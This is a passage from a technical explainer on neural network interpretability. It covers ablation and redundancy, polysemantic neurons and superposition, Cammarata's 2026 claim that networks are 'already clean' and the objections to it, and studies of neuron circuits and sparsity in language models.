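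The weights also partly predict the strength of these links. The more closely a main neuron's outgoing weights matched a later component's incoming weights, the more strongly the two tended to be linked, with Spearman correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This measure predicts how strongly one component affects another's contribution, but not whether the later one supports or opposes the earlier one. It also requires knowing which neurons are the main ones.

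### What a small effect supports

If removing a unit barely changes performance, the network can do without it on inputs like those tested, as long as everything else stays in place. This is a good reason to prune that unit, but not to prune another with an equally small effect at the same time, because the two may be copies. It is safer to measure the second unit's effect again after removing the first.

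Arguing that a unit has no useful function would require removing its likely substitutes along with it, including units with similar activations or weights and later units that become more active in its absence. If the effect is still small, the argument is stronger, although an untested substitute may remain.

A small effect also does not show that the network would have learned equally well without the unit. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) makes the related point that removing a component after training is not the same as training a network without it. Large effects can mislead for the same reason, since removing a component may badly damage a trained network even if a network trained without it would not need it.

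Redundancy also complicates tests of whether weights predict importance. Two copies of a unit with large weights may both contribute strongly to the right answer, but ablating them one at a time gives each an importance of zero. A predictor that ranks them highly would then seem wrong, even though the two units matter together. Some of the weak correlations between weight size and ablation damage may therefore come from how researchers measured importance. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because weight size was also a worse guide than Shapley values when Ghorbani and Zou removed groups of filters.

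## Neurons that respond to several things

Some units respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and units that respond to only one thing monosemantic. Because of polysemantic units, much of the field came to believe that explaining a network unit by unit was close to hopeless. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had helped make the case for this view, argued that it rested largely on misreadings.

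### What counts as one role

There are at least three ways to decide whether a unit has a single role:

- One concept: everything that strongly activates the unit is an example of the same thing, as in the selectivity claim about grandmother cells.
- One family of related concepts: the inputs differ, but a person can say how they are connected.
- One use by later layers: the inputs may have nothing in common, as long as the unit's activation does the same thing to the rest of the network each time.

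Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how its role is defined. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that first detected the sound "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This neuron is polysemantic by the strictest definition, but it has one role if a family of related concepts is enough. Its responses cannot show what later layers do with it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, defines a neuron's role mainly by its function in the network.

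*NeuronScope* (2026) describes neurons automatically. It treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K groups, each with its own concept, and writes a separate explanation for each group. A monosemantic neuron has K = 1, so the method gives a count rather than a yes-or-no answer to whether a neuron is monosemantic. But K depends on how finely one divides the texts, since "diy" and "do it yourself" could be one group or two.

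### The evidence against single roles

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They relied partly on feature visualization, which starts with a meaningless image and adjusts its pixels step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, the unit was not detecting any feature that cats and cars share, as far as anyone could tell.

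Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023 a team at OpenAI, including Cammarata, had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, based on texts that activated it. A model used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word, and the team compared the predictions with the real activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

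The test is so demanding that a neuron counts as unexplained even if the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with its real activations, because they then capture at most 36 per cent of the variance. A neuron can also fail because GPT-4 missed what its texts had in common, or because the predictions were poor even though the explanation was right. The 1.7 per cent is therefore a low estimate of how many neurons have a role that a person could name.

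Human raters did not do much better in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study Anthropic published the same year. They scored neurons in a small one-layer language model by how well they could interpret them, with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). For each feature of the text, such as whether it is in French, they trained a simple classifier to detect the feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If one neuron works about as well as a hundred, the information is concentrated in that neuron. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features were spread over small combinations of polysemantic neurons, but middle layers seemed to have dedicated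 neurons for broader features of the context, such as the language of a passage.

Sparse probing therefore gave evidence for both sides. It cannot show that a neuron has only one role, because a neuron that reliably detects French might also respond to things the researchers did not test. It also does not show that the model uses the neuron, as the sentiment neuron demonstrated.

### Superposition

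The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network that needs more features than it has units lets unrelated features share units. Suppose a network has four units, A to D, and needs to detect six features. It can give each feature its own pair of units:

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
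| Poems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridges | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flames | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To detect cats, a unit in the next layer adds A and B, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. A cat gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A car activates A but not B, so it gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Flames give −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Five similar units can detect the other features, and all six give the right output if only one feature is present. But a picture of a cat next to flames activates all four units, so the network also detects cars, poems, dice and bridges that are not there. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same problem in a code that fits five concepts into two units, where a dog and a heart together might look like an apple.

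Such mistakes matter little if the features are rare. If each of the six features appears in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only 0.15 per cent of images. If each appears in 20 per cent, the figure is 34 per cent. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely appear.

In this example unit A responds to cats, cars and poems, but no common feature explains the grouping, since the code would work equally well if poems and flames changed places. A's class selectivity index would be only 0.43. Yet removing A would leave the network unable to detect cats, cars or poems, because the input from one active unit does not exceed the amount subtracted. A unit can therefore matter a great deal even if no single description fits it.

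*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about a unit, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. If there are more features than units, some units must respond to more than one feature, but this can also happen when there are enough units for every feature. For example, suppose two features have strengths x and y, and two units compute x + y and x + 2y. Both units respond to both features, and the next layer can recover y by subtracting the first activation from the second.

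### Sparse autoencoders

If units really are in superposition, it makes sense to look for the features instead. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It has one hidden layer, often many times larger than the layer it examines, and learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its hidden units inactive. A common version of its loss is

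‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, f₁ to fₙ are the activations of its hidden units (which are never negative), and λ sets how strongly it penalizes activity.

In the four-unit example, an autoencoder could copy A, B, C and D into four hidden units. A picture of one feature would then activate two of them, giving a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder could instead learn the six detectors for cats, cars and so on, and the same picture would activate only one, giving a penalty of λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the one with a hidden unit for each feature has the lower loss. Researchers call such hidden units learned features.

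In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median interpretability score was 12 out of 14 for learned features and 0 for neurons. Sparse autoencoders then became a standard tool. However, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that quantitative comparison with neurons was still lacking. The disadvantage of sparse autoencoders is that researchers study an approximation of the network. A learned feature may be easy to understand partly because the autoencoder's training rewarded simple patterns of activity.

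Neurons also compare better with learned features than the 2023 scores suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Explaining a model's behaviour with neurons therefore need not involve more units than explaining it with those features. This removes one reason for preferring learned features, though it does not show that each neuron has one role.

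### Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata mainly claims that networks group related things together in their units and do not start packing unrelated things together when they run short of space. He calls the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

According to an extract quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata looked again at a grid of images for the cat-and-car unit, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. He decided that the unit detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Other things it responds to, according to press accounts, include foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet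 train.

According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, researchers missed this because the older feature visualizations relied on shortcuts. The training images include so many cats and dogs that the optimized pictures picked up whiskers and fur, which researchers then took for the unit's subject. Cammarata's team kept the optimization closer to the way real images activate the network. They also looked at what pushes the unit in the opposite direction and found round faces, balls and wheels.

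The round shapes in this second check help a person work out what the unit's incoming weights measure, but later layers receive no signal from the unit that an object is round. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so when a round object makes the unit's weighted sum negative, the unit outputs zero, just as it does for a picture that leaves the sum at zero.

*Zoom In* also gave an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog units. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the network stored the car feature there for later units to recover. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses the combination. Gao reports that his team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" units detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Their output goes to circuits for both cars and dogs. In the passages that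 Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata counts more than a hundred such pose units in InceptionV1. He knows of no other published circuit like the one in *Zoom In*, so if he is right about this one, a well-known piece of direct evidence for superposition no longer holds.

### Changing the architecture

The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no units that people could easily interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but changed its design, using improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single unit responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds.

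This is a good argument against the simplest version of the superposition explanation. If the old units were polysemantic only because the network had too few of them, a network of the same size trained on the same images should also have polysemantic units. However, units can become easier to interpret while other features become harder to find. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier change to the activation function of language models that raised the share of neurons with a quick, clear interpretation from 35 to 60 per cent, but may also have hidden other features. Counting interpretable units would not reveal features that exist only as weak activity across many units.

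Cammarata's team also tried to force superposition to appear. As Gao describes it, they cut one of InceptionV1's early layers, which no connection bypasses, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were interpretable, but they responded to a broader range of features than the original units. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten units that had each responded to curves at a particular angle. Two others responded to various kinds of circle.

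Cammarata's hypothesis predicts this result, but the result is a weaker test of superposition than it seems, because curves and circles appear in almost every photograph and superposition works badly for common features, as the four-unit example shows. A defender of the hypothesis could also expect the network to merge similar curve detectors in this case. Squeezing a late layer, where features such as bullet trains are rare, would be a harder test.

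### Offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit starts by responding to one thing, extends to something related, and may then extend from there. His main example is the neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". Gao gives the example of a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers that extends to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might think the unit mixed them at random.

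A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so the idea explains something only if the intermediate steps appear in the right order as the network trains. Cammarata says that he has now watched units develop and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also describes a neuron that responded to "pr" and, for no apparent reason, to seemingly random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". This is more convincing than a chain from flowers to broccoli, because the decoded text could easily have lacked "pr".

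### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model from Alibaba, to find out how common single roles are. Its neurons can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, and the two can mean different things, so he counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately and calls it a pole. In this preliminary audit, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main role, often with small related ones. About 7 per cent had two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

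The share with one main job is lower for whole neurons than for poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, then between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have one at each pole, or 81 per cent if the two poles are independent. Even these neurons may have two different jobs, one for each sign.

Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the figure depends on what counts as a single thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. His tools also make mistakes. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool used only earlier text. He puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent in small samples that he studied more closely, considering strong activations.

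### Objections to the percentages

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

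Nanda is right that the definition is loose, since it allows offshoots. The "diy" neuron would fail the strictest definition. Cammarata answers that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for deciding whether networks pack unrelated things together, but less so for predicting a neuron's activations, because a description that leaves out the offshoots will sometimes be wrong. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

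Mowshowitz objects to comparing the 1.7 per cent from 2023 with the 90 per cent from 2026, because the two figures come from different tests and different models. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, which uses GPT-2 XL, the same model as in 2023. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in that model have just one main meaning.

| Model | What counts as success | Share |
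|---|---|---|
| Language model before the SoLU change | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| The same kind of model with SoLU | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 60% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | An explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | About 70% of neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job | About 90% of poles |

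GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a more lenient test. Sampling error explains little of it, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about 4 points. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would show how much of the rise comes from the tools. The first row suggests that the choice of test matters a lot, since people had already found clear hypotheses for 35 per cent of neurons in another model before GPT-4 explained so few.

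The 20-point difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B is also hard to interpret because GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17, which leaves its neurons with almost no negative pole. If the poles in Qwen3-32B were independent, the comparable figure for whole neurons would be 81 per cent, which would halve the difference.

Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In an example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something dangerous when it and a neuron for socks are both active. This objection would remain even if every neuron had one role by the strictest definition, because their combined effect would still need explaining.

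### Was the V shape fitted afterwards?

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than the original wording, which was that it is not a cat-and-car neuron but a V-shape neuron. The two versions make different predictions about new images:

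| Image | Only the V shape matters | Only cats and cars matter | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Cat with a round face | Weak | Strong | Medium |
| Corner of a pool table | Strong | Weak | Medium |
| Snail's shell | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The pool table, the flames and the bullet train count against the idea that only cats and cars matter. To decide between the other two possibilities, one would need images of round-faced cats and round-fronted cars, and would have to compare how strongly the unit responds to each kind. If both the shape and the type of object matter, "V shape" explains why cats and cars share a unit but does not fully describe what the unit detects.

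"V shape" is also a flexible description. A dobermann's head is roughly wedge-shaped, so someone who knew only the description might have expected the unit to respond to it. Cat legs, which were part of the original report, could count as a V only when they meet at an angle. Someone who did not propose the description and does not know the activations should therefore decide which images contain a V.

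The more descriptions a person considers, the more likely it also becomes that a wrong one will fit by luck. Suppose a wrong description has an even chance of fitting each image. The chance that it fits all of ten images is 1 in 1,024. If a person considers 100 such descriptions, the chance that at least one fits all ten is about 9 per cent. If the person then tests the chosen description on ten new images, the chance that it fits all of them by luck is again 1 in 1,024.

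One could also create artificial polysemantic units by mixing the most activating images of two randomly chosen units. If people (or the AI tools used in the audit) found a unifying description for most of these too, their success with real units would be little evidence that those units respond to a single thing. The same kind of control would help with the Qwen3-32B figures, which depend on an equally flexible judgement of whether two jobs are related.

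Retraining the network from different random weights would test whether the grouping is arbitrary. In the four-unit example, cats could be paired with bridges as easily as with cars, so different training runs should produce different mixtures. If cats and cars kept ending up in the same unit along with other pointed things, that would suggest the unit responds to a feature they share.

The network's weights provide evidence about what a unit detects that does not depend on how people describe it. A V detector should have large positive weights from earlier units that respond to slanting edges, and those same units should drive its response to both cats and cars. In a mixture, the response to cats would come from units for cat parts, such as eyes, and the response to cars from units for car parts, such as headlights. Ablating the earlier units could distinguish the two. The V shape would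 be a good account of how the unit works if removing the slanting-edge units weakened both responses equally and removing the units for eyes or headlights did little.

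## What single neurons contribute in language models

The argument over the cat-and-car unit was mostly about what activates it. In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Goodfire published studies of how active neurons in language models affect the rest of the network. Their results make single neurons look easier to understand than they do when judged by what activates them.

### Gate, input and output vector

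Researchers call the running sum in a transformer the residual stream. It is a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that several of these studies use, each list has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

For each token, a gated neuron uses its gate weights, its "up" weights and its outgoing weights, which form its output vector **w**, as follows:

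1. Multiply the residual stream by the gate weights and add up the products to get g. Do the same with the "up" weights to get u.
2. Apply the activation function SiLU to g. SiLU(g) is g/(1 + e^(−g)), which is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative.
3. Multiply SiLU(g) by u. The result is the neuron's activation.
4. Multiply **w** by the activation and add it to the residual stream.

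| g | u | Activation | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 **w** |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.72 **w** |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28 **w** |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28 **w** |

The gate is open in the first two rows and almost closed in the last two. When it is open, the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts **w**, so Cammarata counted the two signs as separate poles.

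A neuron's output vector is the same for every text, so its outgoing weights fix what it can add. The gate and "up" weights, together with the text, determine when the neuron adds this vector and how much of it.

It is harder to tell from the weights when a neuron activates, because its input depends on everything the earlier layers have computed. Little computation comes before the neurons in the first layer, and *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this in GPT-2 small. The share of attention that a head gives to each earlier token normally depends on all the other tokens through a common denominator. In some heads that spread their attention widely and mostly ignore content, this denominator hardly varies, so the researchers could estimate it from a sample text. They then used the weights to approximate how the surrounding words affect each first-layer neuron.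 One neuron found this way distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

### Reading output vectors as words

The simplest way to interpret a neuron's output vector is to multiply it by the weights that turn the final residual stream into token scores. If the result for "John" is large and positive, the neuron directly raises the score of "John" whenever its activation is positive. The same formula applies to the last hidden layer of an image classifier, with classes in place of tokens. For a neuron in an earlier layer, however, this calculation leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output.

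The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced it in 2026 in its Transformer Circuits Thread. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here approximate how much each number in a later state changes when a number in an earlier state changes slightly. Averaging Jacobians over many positions in many texts gives one table for each layer. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by its layer's table estimates what the neuron's contribution becomes by the end of the network, and the result can be read as token scores.

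Reading neurons this way depends on data as well as weights, because the averages come from running the model on text. But once the tables exist, one can read every neuron without recording when it is active. The averages can also be poor. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each and mostly discards the clusters that give bad readings. It revealed the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably.

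Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to compare what activates a neuron with what it adds. One of their examples is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. (Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so the vector that stands for "John" is −**w**.)

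This neuron looks like a mixture of hacking and the Bible when judged by its inputs. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to describe what activates each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures, but its description of this neuron does not mention John. The neuron is polysemantic by the strictest definition, but it makes the same contribution in both cases.

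Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If a neuron's output vector stood for both "John" and "tractor", the neuron would promote both words every time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the one that did not fit.

This claim differs from Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of poles have one main role, because it concerns what a neuron adds and allows any mixture of inputs. A neuron could still have two unrelated roles, one at each pole, since it can never add **w** and subtract it at the same time. A lens that translates vectors into words could miss a contribution that has no word, such as one that tracks a sentence's grammar.

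### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by adding a neuron's output to a different layer from its own. If each layer had its own code, the moved output would have had an unrelated effect or none. Earlier studies had suggested that the same vector means different things in, for example, layers 10 and 20, which would make neurons difficult to compare across layers.

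The running sum helps explain why, because anything a neuron adds in layer 10 is still part of the sum in layer 30 unless a later component subtracts it. If the later layers used a different code, these earlier contributions would act as noise.

A shared code would also make it easier to look for redundant neurons. If the output vectors of two neurons in different layers point in nearly the same direction, the neurons add nearly the same thing, and either might make up for the loss of the other. Comparing weights could suggest which neurons to remove together, but it would not show whether they are ever active on the same text.

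### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to find out where a model stores facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are distributed across neurons but still interpretable.

Here the code is distributed across neurons whose individual roles can be identified, whereas in the debate about grandmother cells, a distributed code usually meant cells whose roles were hard to identify. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 25 neurons each contribute 0.2 points to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 4.8 points and the same answer. If nothing compensates, all 25 must be removed to erase the lead. Each neuron could therefore have an obvious role but almost no importance by itself.

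A readable neuron can still be a useful detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for neurons that could detect harmful text. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained classifiers have an advantage because they can combine evidence from many neurons and learn how much weight to give each. Like the sentiment neuron's success with reviews, these results concern what neurons respond to and do not show that the model depends on them.

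### Grouping a neuron's uses into modes

Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's roles by its connections. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

For each of a neuron's important activations, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it. They then grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the same neurons are involved in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the great majority of their effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

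Modes defined this way depend less on whether a person can see a connection between texts, which was the weakness of the V-shape explanation. But the number of modes still depends on how similar two traces must be to be grouped into one mode. Tigges and colleagues also included random directions as a baseline, because a small number of modes would mean little if arbitrary mixtures of neurons had equally few.

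### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. They tested the descriptions by giving them to a judge model:

- Detection: the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text.
- Simulation: the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it was strong. Using the predicted activations in place of the real ones recovered 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored.
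- Synthesis: given only a description, the judge wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A vague description such as "places in the American West" could do nearly as well on the detection test as an exact one, because random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado. An accuracy of 95 per cent is also less useful for rare events. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions, the neuron will fire in fewer than 2 per cent of the passages the judge picks.

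The simulation test is more demanding and closer to the question of importance, because it gives most weight to activations that affect the model's predictions. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 of these could be reversed, a score of 73 per cent would mean that the description reversed about 5.8. This score isn't comparable with those from the 2023 test on GPT-2 XL, which also counted variation in activation that didn't affect the output.

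The synthesis test is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons. It does not rule out other causes, since text about Colorado could produce a record activation in the Colorado neuron even if it also responds to tornadoes.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features by comparing the smallest sets of each that could produce a given behaviour. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They measured how much higher the model scored the right form than the wrong one.

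A set of neurons that produces a behaviour is called a circuit. They scored each circuit in two ways, using mean ablation:

- Faithfulness is how much of the lead remains when only the neurons in the circuit work normally. A perfect circuit scores 1.
- Completeness is how much of the lead remains when the circuit is ablated and all other neurons work normally. A perfect circuit scores 0.

Faithfulness and completeness are both measured relative to the lead that remains when every neuron is ablated. Suppose this baseline is 1 point and the intact model's lead is 4. If a circuit alone gives a lead of 3.9, its faithfulness is (3.9 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.97. If the lead without the circuit is 1.1, its completeness is (1.1 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.03.

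The second score, completeness, helps detect redundant copies that a circuit leaves out. If either of two copies is enough to produce the right answer, a circuit containing only one has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But ablating that copy leaves the other one working, so completeness is also 1, which is the worst possible score and shows that the circuit is missing something.

Circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfect on both measures. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the circuits may contain fewer distinct neurons. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

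Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. The first is that researchers used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which is the sum of all its neurons' contributions, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning useful information with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable acts on single coordinates of the output. This difference in size is also evidence that neurons are better units of analysis than other directions in the same layer.

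The second reason is how researchers estimated each neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues multiply the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, much as the Taylor score does, but treat parts of the network as fixed when computing that gradient. For example, SiLU(3) is 2.86. The true slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 3 gives 3.26, which is larger than the actual output. But SiLU(g) can be written as g times a factor, which is 0.953 when g = 3. Holding that factor fixed gives 0.953 × 3 = 2.86, the exact output. Where the network multiplies two numbers, as in a gated neuron, the method halves the gradient to avoid counting the same effect twice.

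### How many neurons a model needs at once

The circuits for verb forms are small partly because the task is narrow. Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for ordinary text. For every token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the selected experts have 4,096 neurons per layer, keeping the strongest 320 (7.8 per cent) raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

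This test removes thousands of neurons at once, so redundancy among them cannot hide their importance. The weakly active neurons together matter little for that token, but they may matter for others. The selection changes from token to token, so one cannot permanently delete 92 per cent of the neurons and keep a working model. If a random 7.8 per cent were kept each time, more than 99 per cent of the neurons would be kept at least once within 60 tokens.

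All these figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It let each model's loss rise by at most 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

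| Family of dense models | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Part of this rise is due to depth, because the largest model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18. The number needed per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

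Whether larger models are sparser therefore depends on whether one looks at the share of neurons or the number. The share better reflects how selectively a model uses its capacity. The number matters more for explaining a prediction neuron by neuron, and 286,000 neurons for a single token are far too many for a person to examine.

The Goodfire figure of 7.8 per cent also leaves out one expert that is active for every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. When inneratom-ai included it, the share kept under their rule was about 18 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the required share to 12 per cent, still well below the share in the largest Gemma 3 model.

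Neurons in experts can also look more selective than they are, because the router sends each expert only some of the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

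The post tests sparsity, so despite its title, it does not refute the claim that most neurons have one role. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token and still have a clear role for each. Its neuron counts may also be too high, because the test ranks neurons by activation alone. A neuron with a large activation but a short output vector adds little, yet the test ranks it above more useful neurons with smaller activations.

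The 286,000 neurons per token and the 200 neurons in a verb circuit are also compatible. The larger figure is for predicting the next token in ordinary text, while the smaller one is for a single difference between two verb forms, with mean ablation keeping every other neuron at its average contribution. A neuron that helps the model write English but acts the same for singular and plural subjects would count among the 286,000 but not the 200.

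### What carries over to image classifiers

Each unit in the last hidden layer of an image classifier has one outgoing weight for each class, so reading these weights requires no lens. If the bed unit's layer fed the class scores directly, we could use the unit's outgoing weights to list the classes it would support or oppose.

Earlier layers of networks such as AlexNet and VGG have no running sum. Each layer passes its activations through new weights, so there is no reason to expect a unit's output to mean the same thing two layers later. ResNets have a running sum, but the original design applies ReLU to it after each addition and changes the number of feature maps several times. Moving a unit's output to another layer might work between layers that have the same number of feature maps, and trying this would be a useful test of how far the language-model result extends.

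The difference between overall and class importance carries over more easily to language models. A neuron that adds "John" resembles the unit for beds, except that a language model has far more classes. Suppose "John" is the right next token once in 10,000 tokens, and removing the neuron raises the loss by 2 in those cases. The average loss would rise by only 0.0002.

### Readable neurons and important neurons

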